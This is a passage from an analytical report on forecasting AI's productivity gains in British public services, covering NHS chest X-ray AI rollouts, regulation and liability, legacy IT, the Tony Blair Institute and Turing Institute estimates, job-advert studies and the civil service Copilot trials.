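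Each trust also had to give its own approval. Many would not or could not process another trust's forms, and some approval meetings happened only rarely. One trust saved time by inviting its clinical safety officer to go through the risk documents at a long project meeting. Dedicated project managers also helped. In trusts without one, clinicians and other staff managed the project on top of their own jobs.

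The trusts were all preparing to use similar tools for similar work, but some started more than a year after others. The difference is almost entirely in *a*, and a description of radiologists' tasks would not help predict it.

The evaluation's interviews show which obstacles people noticed, but not how many weeks of delay each one caused. The evaluators interviewed mainly the people running the projects and, because of the delays, had no time to study the tools in daily use. A hospital without national funding would probably find the process harder.

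### What happened once the tools were in use

The same team published the second phase of its evaluation in March 2026, and three of its researchers explained the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the team could measure it, the AI moved about 90% of highly suspicious images to the front of the queue. Hospitals were more likely to report on suspected cancers within 24 hours than on less urgent images. That comparison doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because hospitals can put urgent cases first without it.

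Some trusts followed up more patients after introducing AI and others followed up fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. Trusts without a serious shortage of CT capacity did better, which fits the LungIMPACT finding that faster reports alone did not lead to faster diagnoses.

The tools appeared to be cost-effective. Overall costs were lower than in the period just before the tools arrived, and patients had a negligible health gain, measured in quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). The evidence that the tools were cost-effective therefore depends on the lower costs, but the cost data had gaps because trusts reconstructed them afterwards. A comparison with the previous period also can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed at the time.

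Installation was cheap compared with a radiology department's budget, but it took up staff time. Trusts moved data managers, IT specialists and sometimes clinicians into project management, either on top of their normal work or instead of it. Some had never run such a project, which in some cases delayed the start. A forecast that counts the hours radiologists save but not the hours these people spend will overstate the net saving.

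One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt. When a hospital depends on one small company, *a* can suddenly return to zero, whereas forecasts of diffusion usually assume that use only rises. Two suppliers held nearly all the contracts in the networks studied, so a single failure could affect many hospitals.

Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the researchers, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects of AI. The ability to monitor had apparently not influenced which sites received funding. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that only 8 of the 11 networks they counted had submitted figures on their performance before AI. Without those figures, nobody can measure *g* or *k* for a trust, so a wrong forecast may stay uncorrected.

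Staff at individual trusts sometimes describe much larger benefits. In *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, Phillips reports that the trust's radiographers and AI team called the results "phenomenal". Such accounts tend to come from places where the project went well, so a forecaster should prefer results from many trusts. Even at the Royal Surrey, the tool took six months to spread from patients referred by family doctors, in September 2024, to the emergency department, in March 2025.

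### The plan to reach every trust by 2029

In June 2026 the government promised another £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. Half of the trusts already had them, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). That leaves about 60 acute trusts, so fewer than two a month would need to start. In the first round, 43 trusts started within 13 months of the first site going live. The target looks realistic, although the remaining trusts may include the least prepared.

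The department's evidence of benefit is weaker. It reports "early data" that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". It is unclear whether the two figures cover the same kind of case. The announcement also mentions no comparison with trusts that had no AI.

The department also says the tools have given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) describes the same four million as patients whose assessment the tools supported. This figure measures use rather than benefit, so it gives a forecaster evidence only about *a*.

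### Reading a normal chest X-ray without a human

In the networks studied, a person still made every decision. Staff were supposed to look at the AI's result only after finishing their own assessment. Under that rule, AI can change the order of the queue or catch something the reader missed, but it cannot shorten the reading. The possible savings are much larger if software can report normal X-rays without anyone looking at them.

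A hypothetical hospital shows how much the rule matters. It takes 60,000 chest X-rays a year, and staff spend three minutes reporting on each, or 3,000 hours in total. Its software can identify 30% of the X-rays as normal with high confidence.

| Rule | What staff do | Hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software may report confident normals alone | They never see 18,000 of the X-rays | 900 |
| A person must confirm each report | They spend two minutes instead of three on those 18,000 | 300 |
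| A person must read first, then check the AI's result | They spend 20 extra seconds on every X-ray | -333 |

The task and the software are the same in every row, so any exposure score would be too. Only the rule differs, and the hospital gains 900 hours or loses 333 depending on which one applies. The rule in the last row may still be worth the time if the extra check catches cancers.

Countries regulate this through two kinds of law: laws on which products companies may sell, and laws on who is responsible for a patient's care.

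In England, the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, last reviewed in January 2023, says that only qualified and trained people can be responsible for evaluating an X-ray, and that AI may support their decision but not replace it. Device law is more permissive. Behold.ai's red dot program has British approval as a medical device and can issue a finished report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal. The NHS trust in Somerset began using it in December 2022, and the trust for Calderdale and Huddersfield followed in March 2023. The two positions seem compatible only if a qualified person remains responsible for the software's reports.

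In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, which lets a company sell it in every member country. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained one in 2022 for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. But EU radiation law still requires a health professional to take clinical responsibility for each X-ray, and each country decides who qualifies. The British regulations are similar because they implemented the same EU directive. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI.

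Hospitals can also be stricter than device law. Oxipit says in its *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that its autonomous reports are in use and that a hospital can send them to a low-priority queue for a person to review. A hospital that reviews them all is in the second row of the table, even though its software is approved for the first. Oxipit has an interest in making these claims, and they don't show how many hospitals let the reports go out unread.

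In the United States, the limit applies to the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for software that helps radiologists decide which images to read first. By definition, this software does not remove any case from the radiologist's queue, so on its own it saves no reading time. A company would need a separate authorisation to sell software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist.

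A forecaster applying an estimate from one of these places to another would therefore have to check both kinds of law. An American estimate based on triage software would be too low for a European hospital that lets software report normal X-rays, and an estimate based on that European hospital would be too high for most English hospitals.

The English position may change. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up a national commission on AI in health care, and a call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Of the 761 respondents, 73% did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across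 the profession.

The commission's recommendations came out in September in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government accepted all 44 a month later in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't itself change the law, so a forecast for English hospitals should assume that a person remains responsible and show separately what would follow if the rule changed.

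Researchers are also still testing the software. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at several centres, in which the software analysed real patients' images but its results did not affect their care. Silent trials let hospitals measure errors before they rely on a tool, but they add months to the timetable.

### Who answers for a mistake

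Even where the law lets software work alone, doctors may not trust it if they are held responsible for its errors. Speakers at the 2026 European radiology congress expected the human to remain ultimately responsible when AI misses something, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026). A radiologist in that position has good reason to look at the image again, which eliminates the time saving.

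Some senior clinicians in the AI Diagnostic Fund asked who would be accountable if the AI missed a condition, and Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues found that the training did not answer them. The magazine Pulse reports that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers in England, has also warned that "accountability and liability can be unclear" when AI writes up notes in family doctors' practices. Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the CQC does not approve particular products, so a hospital can't rely on its approval.

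The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* calls for a national deliberation on medical liability. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* describes support for sharing responsibility across the system, but split opinions among patients and the public about liability. Until liability is settled, two hospitals under the same law may use the same tool differently because their lawyers advise them differently.

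### Old systems in British government

A legacy system is old software or equipment that an organisation still depends on but can't easily connect to new tools. The usual figure for Britain is that 28% of government systems rely on unacceptably outdated technology. It comes from a 2025 review by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Government Digital Service, cited in *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025). Hoskins gives the example of the Police National Computer, which went live in 1974 and was still running in 2025.

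The 28% is an estimate for central government, so it does not apply directly to hospitals or police forces. It is also a share of systems rather than of work. One old system may handle millions of benefit claims while another serves a single office, so multiplying a savings forecast by 72% would not reliably correct for old systems. A forecaster would need to know which tasks depend on those systems and how many hours staff spend on those tasks.

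Old software can cancel out the time AI saves, even when staff use AI for every case. Suppose a benefits clerk takes five minutes to write a decision letter, and AI can draft it in one. If the case system can't connect to the AI, the clerk also spends three minutes copying details out of the system and one minute pasting the letter back. The letter still takes five minutes, so *g* is 0, although the task would get the highest exposure score.

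The chest X-ray programme suggests that differences between computer systems cause trouble as well as their age, since even modern systems need separate connections if they differ. Its evaluators found that the trusts' systems came from different suppliers and were set up differently, so staff had to repeat the work of connecting them.

Replacing the old systems is slow and risky. In the same review, officials rated only 9% of current major IT upgrades as highly likely to succeed. Hoskins argues that the underlying cause is institutional, because politicians gain more from announcing new projects than from years of maintenance. If that is right, a forecast for a British public body should not assume its computers will be modern by the time AI is ready.

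### Could AI agents work around the obstacles?

Some people reply that AI itself will remove these obstacles. An AI agent can operate a program as a clerk does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. An organisation could then use AI with its old software without replacing it or paying a supplier to build a connection. In the example of the benefits letter, the agent would do the copying and pasting, and the task would take one minute plus any time the clerk spent checking, instead of five minutes.

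The reply is strong for work of that kind. Agents could also help with several causes of delay in the chest X-ray programme by summarising long bids, copying the same information into each trust's approval forms, and collecting monitoring data from separate systems. General tools already avoid some of the work of connecting systems because they run inside software that staff have. Digital Health reports that NHS England is rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, to 505,000 staff.

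But the timetable of the chest X-ray programme suggests that connecting the tools caused the smaller part of the delay. Networks A, B and C signed their contracts 4, 6 and 10 months late, and their first trusts went live 9, 7 and 13 months late. Across the three networks, 20 of the 29 months of delay, or 69%, had built up by the time the contracts were signed. If the delay is measured to when the last tools in each network went live, the share is 20 of 37 months, or 54%.

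An agent that connected every tool instantly could therefore have removed at most 31 to 46% of the delay. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because trusts also used that part of the delay for approvals and training. Agents could have shortened the purchasing stage by helping panels read the bids, but they could not have signed a contract, settled a legal challenge from a losing supplier or given a network authority over its trusts.

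| Obstacle | What an agent could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Time spent preparing documents | The rule itself |
| Liability | Little | The question of who answers for the agent's mistakes |
| Data protection | Some of the form-filling | The decision to let the agent see the records |
| Purchasing | Time spent reading and comparing bids | Budgets, signatures and disputes |
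| Connection | Copying between systems, and some custom software | Breakdowns, and records that exist only on paper |
| Staff time | Part of the testing and data collection | Training, and checking the agent's work |

An agent also needs its own permission and login to use a hospital's systems, and the hospital needs to be able to trace what the agent did. One site in the evaluation could not control access to its diagnostic system for each person, so it had to keep a separate log of who had completed the training. A hospital that can't distinguish individual staff members in a system will struggle to supervise an agent there.

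British evidence from 2026 on agents in health care mostly covers how to approve them for use, not how well they work with old hospital software. The national commission proposed that agents, like health professionals, should show their ability over time before taking on more complex work, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. HTN reports that the commission also suggested authorising AI in stages, starting with health care providers that can show they are ready for it.

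Under a staged system of this kind, the best-organised hospitals would get agents first. The trusts with the oldest and most varied computer systems would probably get them last, even though they have the most to gain from an agent that can work around those systems.

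## Forecasts for the British public sector, step by step

The best-known forecast of what AI could do for British public services is *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, published in July 2024 by the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank. It forecasts an eventual saving of £37 billion a year after costs, or nearly 1.3% of national output. This assumes that the government can overcome problems with purchasing, data and old software in about ten years. Most of the other inputs come from America or from a language model.

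### How the Blair Institute reached £37 billion

The forecast takes five steps. Card, in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, describes the first, in which GPT-4 did the rating.

1. The institute took 19,281 tasks from O\*NET and asked GPT-4 to classify each one by features that affect whether AI can do it. It fed those answers into a second prompt, which asked what kind of AI tool would suit the task, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost.
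2. It applied the results to British public-sector jobs, using the Labour Force Survey, the official household survey of employment. AI could partly automate more than 40% of the tasks and save a fifth of all working time.
3. It set aside 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. There it assumed that AI would reduce unpaid overtime and improve the service without job cuts. The saving fell from a fifth of working time to a sixth.
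4. It applied that saving to a wage bill of £240 billion, which gave £41 billion a year.
5. It subtracted long-run running costs of about £4 billion a year, which left £37 billion.

| Factor | What the institute used | Status |
|---|---|---|
| N, workers | Nearly 6 million public employees | Measured in Britain |
| s, share of time | The tasks in O\*NET | Borrowed from America |
| x, exposure | GPT-4's ratings of those tasks | A model's judgement |
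| g, time saved | GPT-4's estimates | A model's judgement, compared with one study |
| a, use | Full use after a rollout over two parliaments | Assumed |
| k, conversion | All saved time cuts costs, except in the short-staffed professions | Assumed |

The third step makes the forecast harder to meet than it looks. Leaving out the 2.3 million people, almost two fifths of the workforce, lowers the saving only from a fifth to a sixth, so the other 3.7 million would have to save about 27% of their time. If ministers took the whole saving as job cuts, about a million posts would go, all from that group.

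The forecast assumes that *a* rises gradually. The institute notes that government IT projects typically take nearly four years, and it assumes an ambitious programme that is largely complete after two parliamentary terms. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reports the resulting savings as £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next.

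In the first five years, costs average £4 billion a year and the cumulative net saving is £15 billion, or £1.80 of benefit for each £1 of cost. Those figures imply gross savings of roughly £34 billion, about a sixth of what full use from the first day would have produced. That share may be optimistic, given how late England's AI Diagnostic Fund ran.

The Tony Blair Institute varied its assumptions about the cost and speed of rollout and found the net benefit "only somewhat sensitive" to them. The final level of use and the conversion rate matter more. If staff used AI in half of the suitable cases, and employers turned half of the saved time into lower staffing, the gross saving would fall from £41 billion to about £10 billion. With running costs still at £4 billion, the net saving would be about £6 billion instead of £37 billion.

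Turning the time saved into money is also a political choice, as the institute acknowledges. The government could cut the workforce by about a sixth and keep the money, or spend the savings on more frontline staff. If it kept the same people and had them do more, public services might improve, but the wage bill would not fall.

### The dispute over asking GPT-4

Most of the criticism was about using one AI model to judge what AI can do. According to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the method to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She argued that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could not turn its output into sound evidence.

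The institute replied that it had written a rubric of rules and refined it on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and published experiments. It then applied the rubric to all of O\*NET. The institute described this as training a version of ChatGPT, but it had given the model better instructions without changing the model.

The reply answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of inaccuracy, because adjusting a rubric until it gives sensible answers on 200 tasks does not show that it will do so on the other 19,000. A stronger test would have been to stop changing the rubric and then compare its scores with existing expert ratings of new tasks.

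The institute also compared its results with an empirical study. It had estimated that AI would save management analysts 24.7% of their time and project management specialists 19.5%, which it called very close to the study's results. But experiments usually time people on a few chosen tasks, while the institute's percentages cover whole jobs, including meetings and other work that AI may barely affect. If the study measured only chosen tasks, a match suggests that the estimates for whole jobs are too high. The comparison also covers only two office occupations, so it is weak evidence for the estimates for teaching assistants or prison officers.

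Another defence was that a language model offers a kind of "wisdom of the crowd", because its training data reflect what many people know. Crowds judge well when their members know something about the question and make different mistakes. In 2024, few people had seen AI used in a British benefits office, so there was little such knowledge for a model to learn from.

Card doubts that human experts would have done much better. For example, one O\*NET task is to compile and analyse data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. People who do this work almost certainly use some form of AI already, and better tools would change the task, so it is unclear what it would mean for AI to "do" it. Card also found that the paper gives too little detail for anyone to repeat the analysis.

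The Consultancy.uk article *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* reports that the journalist Aaron Bastani objected to the institute's funding. He said its largest donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, a data-centre company that could profit from a large public AI programme. The donor's interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, but it does not show which number is wrong.

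Replacing GPT-4 with another rater could change the result a lot, because AI models disagree widely about exposure. But even a perfect rater would be judging American tasks, and the forecast would still assume full use and near-complete conversion.

### What public servants' diaries add

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, replaced the American task list with British data. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated that public servants spend about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI could support.

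The time shares come from an Office for National Statistics survey in which 1,915 public sector workers in Great Britain kept online diaries for two working days in February 2024 (Nguyen, 2025, *Working time in the public sector*). The Turing researchers then scored each of 91 activities from 0 to 1, taking account of how complex it was, how much it involved other people and how serious a mistake would be (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). They adapted the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025).

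The diaries supply s, the factor in the formula that O\*NET measures worst, and they show how much it varies within one country's public sector. Nguyen reports that managing records takes up 2.5% of working hours in secondary schools and over 15% in prisons, probation and the courts. Onslow and colleagues put the exposed share of time at 49% in education and 33% in health care. A hospital planner who used the 41% average would overstate the exposed time by about a quarter. The exposed share is also lower for frontline workers (38%) than for other staff (46%).

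The Office for National Statistics urges caution about the figures because the survey was a pilot, and two days in February may miss work that comes once a term or at the end of the financial year. The scores are judgements about what AI could do, and Onslow and colleagues did not estimate how many people would use it or what it would cost.

The diaries also contain a clue about conversion. Workers said 41% of the time they spent on forms was excessive, but over 18% of the time they spent writing and reviewing reports was insufficient. If AI speeds up forms, staff may be glad to move on to other work. If it speeds up reports, they may use the time to write better ones, which would improve the service without saving any hours.

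### What 193,497 job adverts describe

*Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the Government Digital Service, the team in charge of digital services across British government. It analysed 193,497 civil service vacancies advertised between January 2019 and December 2024. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted 1.54 million tasks from the adverts and scored each from 0 to 1 for exposure to AI. A score of 0.7 or more counted as high.

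For economists, the researchers' scores for O\*NET's 13 core tasks averaged 0.65, while those for the 12 tasks in the international ISCO list averaged 0.74. With a cut-off of 0.7, economists would count as automatable on the ISCO list but not on O\*NET's. The adverts also show how much scores vary within the occupation. They contained 2,773 different economist posts with nearly 21,000 tasks, and the scores spread widely around both averages.

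Job adverts don't list how long each task takes, so Ledingham and colleagues inferred it from the order of the tasks. They assumed that employers list the main duties first, and gave each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it. For one post processing visa applications, this puts the first two of six tasks at an estimated 53% of the week. Both tasks are highly exposed to AI, so the researchers value the potential gain at 53% of the £38,680 salary, or £20,500.

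They count such a gain as higher productivity because the worker would move on to other tasks. If highly exposed tasks fill at least 80% of the week, they instead assume that the whole post could be cut and count the entire salary as a cost reduction. A 50% cut-off would change the visa post from a £20,500 productivity gain to a £38,680 cost reduction, with no change in the job or the AI.

Applying these rules to all 516,150 full-time-equivalent posts gives £5.2 billion a year in productivity gains and £1.1 billion in cost reductions. The £1.1 billion comes from the 80% rule, which covers 34,182 posts, or 6.7% of the workforce. The better-known figure, that about 18% of civil service jobs could be fully automated, comes from a different calculation. It describes a cluster of 34,199 adverts in the sample whose tasks have high average scores with little variation. The similar number of posts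 and adverts is a coincidence.

Nearly half of senior civil service posts fell in the least exposed cluster, compared with 21% of posts in the most junior grades, where staff do more record-keeping and administration. By contrast, studies based on occupational averages often find the highest exposure in well-paid work, so a forecast for a government department may need data by grade.

The adverts are also imperfect evidence, because they describe the job an employer hoped to fill, which may differ from what the person does a year later. Senior posts make up a larger share of adverts than of staff, so the researchers reweighted the sample. They also assumed that AI would remove all the time spent on highly exposed tasks, and asked the model which remaining task each worker should do instead. In the formula, *a*, *g* and *k* are therefore all 1 for the highly exposed tasks.

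### Why 40%, 41% and 18% are different claims

The three headline shares are easy to line up in a speech, but each is a share of something different.

| | Blair Institute | Turing Institute | Job adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Over 40% of tasks | 41% of working time | About 18% of adverts |
| What AI could do | Part of each task | Support the activity | Most of the job's tasks |
| Workforce | All UK public employees | Public sector workers in Great Britain | Civil servants |
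| Source of tasks | American database | British diaries | British adverts |
| Technology | Software, sensors and robots | Generative AI | Generative AI |
| Annual value | £41 billion before costs | None given | £6.3 billion before costs |

If every public servant spent 41% of the week on work that AI could support, the Turing method would give a figure of 41%. But no job would reach the 80% threshold in the job-advert study, so the share of fully automatable jobs would be zero.

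Even the first two figures measure different things, though they seem to confirm each other. The Blair Institute includes robots and AI-enabled sensors, which the Turing researchers leave out. And a share of tasks equals a share of time only if the exposed tasks take as long as the others. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* turned the 41% of time into "up to 41% of tasks".

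If AI halved the time spent on every activity it supports, and everyone used it, the Turing figure of 41% would imply a saving of about 20% of working time, matching the Blair Institute's estimate of a fifth. But this match would depend on those assumptions, because the diaries contain no evidence about how much time AI saves.

Estimates in pounds are further removed from the evidence because each depends on a value for k. Ledingham and colleagues value an hour saved at the worker's salary, whether or not the department gets anything for it. The Blair Institute counts an hour only where a job could be cut. The government has a target of £45 billion in savings from digital technology, of which £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services, according to Microsoft's announcement. Adding these sums together, or using one to support another, would mix the value of time with cash.

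### What staff in the Copilot trials reported

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot from October to December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

That figure is the users' own estimate. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them chose a time range, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts used the middle of each range. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. Most users (82%) said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

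In its announcement, Microsoft scaled the 26 minutes up to 1,130 staff-years a year, which assumes that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as those who answered the survey. About a fifth of licence holders did not use Copilot in a typical month. If they saved nothing, the total falls to about 900 staff-years, and if everyone who did not answer the survey saved nothing, it falls to about 400.

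The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the 12 organisations, added a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for job, background and enthusiasm for AI, and estimates a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but users had volunteered or been nominated for licences, there were no data from before the trial, and both groups reported their own results. The department gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the result and the tool may not transfer to them.

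### What observers found when they timed the work

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) comes closest to a measurement. For a week, 300 of the pilot's roughly 1,000 licence holders recorded each use in a diary. They estimated how long each task would have taken without Copilot, and said whether they had used the result and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all.

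The answers to the last two questions lowered the estimated savings considerably, because the analysts counted the time as a loss if the person threw the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was there. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per use to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Multiplying each task's average by the number of times people reported it gives a saving of about 4.6 hours per diarist per week before these corrections and 2 hours after. Two hours a week is 24 minutes per working day, close to the figure from the larger trial, although both figures rely on users' memories.

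The department then had an observer time six staff with Copilot and five without as they did short tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with, out of 5 | Accuracy without, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
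| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average comes from a few people, and differences in skill could explain some of the gaps, but the pattern is still informative. Copilot helped a great deal with summaries, saved 13 seconds on an email, and produced slides faster but much less accurately. In Excel it made people slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded time saved on data analysis. A forecast that gives all four tasks the same g would get most of them wrong, at least for the Copilot of late 2024.

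Larger timed tests could replace these small samples. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has piloted one in a controlled setting with a representative sample of the workforce and tasks based on O\*NET. Such tests would give a British value for g, although the tasks would still come from an American list.

### From reported minutes to money

A civil servant's standard week is 37 hours, so saving 26 minutes a day frees about 6% of working time, and saving 19 minutes frees about 4%. The Blair Institute's forecast requires a saving of 20% across the public sector, and about 27% from staff outside the short-staffed professions. When the first Copilot results came out, Computer Weekly quoted the institute calling them "yet more evidence of what TBI has long believed". The results are evidence that office staff find the tool useful, but the saving is less than a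 third of the forecast.

The same 6% can be compared with the job-advert study, since both concern civil servants. Ledingham and colleagues put the total salary bill at about £20 billion. If every civil servant saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth about £1.2 billion a year, or £0.9 billion at 19 minutes. The study's total of £6.3 billion is five to seven times as large. The trial figures probably overstate the savings across the civil service, because many participants volunteered and the civil service also employs prison officers and others who do little office work.

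The gap is mostly in *a* and *g*. The Turing researchers estimated that AI could help with activities that take up 46% of non-frontline workers' time. To save 6% of all their time, these staff would have to save about 13% of the time they spend on those activities, including the occasions when they don't use AI. They would do so if they used AI on half of those occasions and saved about a quarter of the time on each. Neither a forecast nor a trial from 2024 can settle what newer tools will do. In one scenario, the Blair Institute assumed that further progress would save another 1% of staff time each year.

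Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public servants in ten countries in March 2025. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in 2023, but only 36% said their organisation had adopted AI. In British health care, 58% had used some form of AI and 33% said their employer had adopted it. Staff can thus start using a chatbot before their employer has bought one, so AI would spread faster than the purchasing timetable suggests.

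But the sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers did not weight it to match the workforce. Bick and colleagues found that, almost a year later, 36% of all British workers used generative AI. The 55% also includes people who had tried it and stopped, so it is too high a value for *a*, even before allowing for how often each person uses it.

The trials provide very little evidence about k. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Productivity was not a main question of the evaluation, so this is more an absence of evidence than a finding of no effect. Some users said they had used the time saved for more strategic work, and others had attended training or taken a lunchtime walk.

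In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, about 80% of users across the four regions said generative AI made them more productive, but only 29% said more was expected of them. If managers were turning the saved hours into extra output, more staff would probably have noticed higher targets. Some of the time may go into better work or less unpaid overtime. The Blair Institute counts this as a benefit for nurses and teachers but leaves it out of its £41 billion.

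These results are a particularly uncertain guide for the NHS, which is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff. The Turing study found less exposed time in health care than anywhere else in the public sector, and the civil service trials mainly involved desk workers. Medical secretaries may save as much time as officials do, but ward nurses may hardly use Copilot, so multiplying 26 minutes by 505,000 would ignore the differences between jobs.

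Official statistics on output would provide a stricter test. Esnaashari and colleagues cite figures showing that productivity in British public services grew by 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, during two decades of digital programmes. Delivering the same services with a sixth less staff time would require output per hour to rise by a fifth, or about 1.8% a year for ten years. The official measure also counts inputs other than staff, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but growth nine times as fast as before would be easy to detect.

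## Other units of analysis, and how to test them

The forecasts for the British public sector all score tasks or activities, then assume or borrow most of *a*, *g* and *k*. A forecaster could instead score and add up another unit of analysis, from a single worker to a whole country. Some of these units cover adoption and conversion better than a task does.

### What a good unit has to do

Ideally, a forecaster could say when AI will raise productivity on a given task by a given percentage. Epoch AI found in its review that no method could do this. It wanted predictions that take account of bottlenecks, incentives and regulation, and that agree with the evidence so far. A unit that supports such predictions has to meet four conditions:

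1. Researchers can observe it in many places.
2. It means the same thing in each place, so they can compare a hospital in Leeds with one in Nairobi.
3. Data about it include what decides adoption and conversion, such as rules, purchasing and who can use the time saved.
4. A forecast built on it predicts results in places that the forecaster did not use to build it.

The second and third conditions conflict. Adding a hospital's computer system, approval rules and queue to a task description makes it better for predicting what that hospital will do, but harder to match with other hospitals.

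| Unit | Factors it covers best | Data that exist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, rated for its country | *x*, part of *a* | AI ratings for 124 countries | Same score for every employer in a country |
| Worker | *s*, *a*, reported *g* | Surveys of skills and AI use | Workers rarely see what happens to the service |
| Job as advertised | *s*, changes in *N* | Online vacancies | Covers only jobs that employers advertise |
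| Chain of tasks | *a*, *g* | A few studies of ordered tasks | Few records of the order of work |
| Pathway | *k* | Trials, times in hospital records | Covers one kind of case |
| Organisation | *a*, part of *k* | Rollout records, surveys of firms | Departments differ |
| Country | *N*, average *a* | Employment statistics, national surveys | Few countries, with many differences |

The *Global Automation Atlas* rates each task separately for each country, which is the smallest change to the usual method. But this approach gives every hospital in England the same score, so it could not have predicted that some trusts would start using chest X-ray tools more than a year after others.

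A survey of workers can measure *s* and *a* in the same people, which avoids multiplying averages from different sources. It can also record pay and skill, which the comparative-advantage model uses to estimate whether AI is worth its cost. It is less useful for *k*, because a medical secretary, for example, knows whether letters take less time but not whether patients get appointments sooner.

Job adverts show changes in what employers want. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that adverts in China have shifted towards creativity and problem-solving and away from skills that AI easily replaces, such as documentation and design. On online freelance platforms, demand for writing, translation and similar skills has fallen by 20 to 50%. But adverts leave out existing staff and much informal work, and they appear only after an employer has decided what to do about AI.

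Analyzing chains of tasks instead of separate tasks accounts for the time workers save by checking several steps at once. But the few existing datasets of ordered tasks don't show how the order differs between countries.

The pathway is the best unit for *k*, because it includes the waits between steps, which bottleneck models need to account for. But a radiologist reads X-rays for many pathways, so time saved in one may shorten the wait in another, and a study of a single pathway would miss that effect. Countries also design pathways differently, as Sweden and the United States do for breast screening.

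Organisations decide on approval, purchasing and computer systems, so they are the natural unit for *a*, and frameworks such as NASSS list what to record about them. Asking only whether an organisation uses AI is of little use to a forecaster, since a hospital would answer yes whether one department used it or all of them. England also has only 124 acute trusts, too few to estimate the separate effects of many characteristics.

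Countries have the best statistics, but there are even fewer of them, and the Atlas's held-out tests used only 12 and 23 countries. A national average also hides the differences between employers that a hospital planner needs to know about.

No unit of analysis meets all four conditions. A finance ministry that wants an economy-wide total could combine task-level analysis with national surveys, while a hospital deciding whether to book more patients needs to study its own care pathways.

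### Why tasks are still worth scoring

Tasks leave out most of what determines adoption and conversion, but no other unit of analysis covers as much work in as many places. Researchers who use the same task list can compare their results, combine them and find each other's mistakes.

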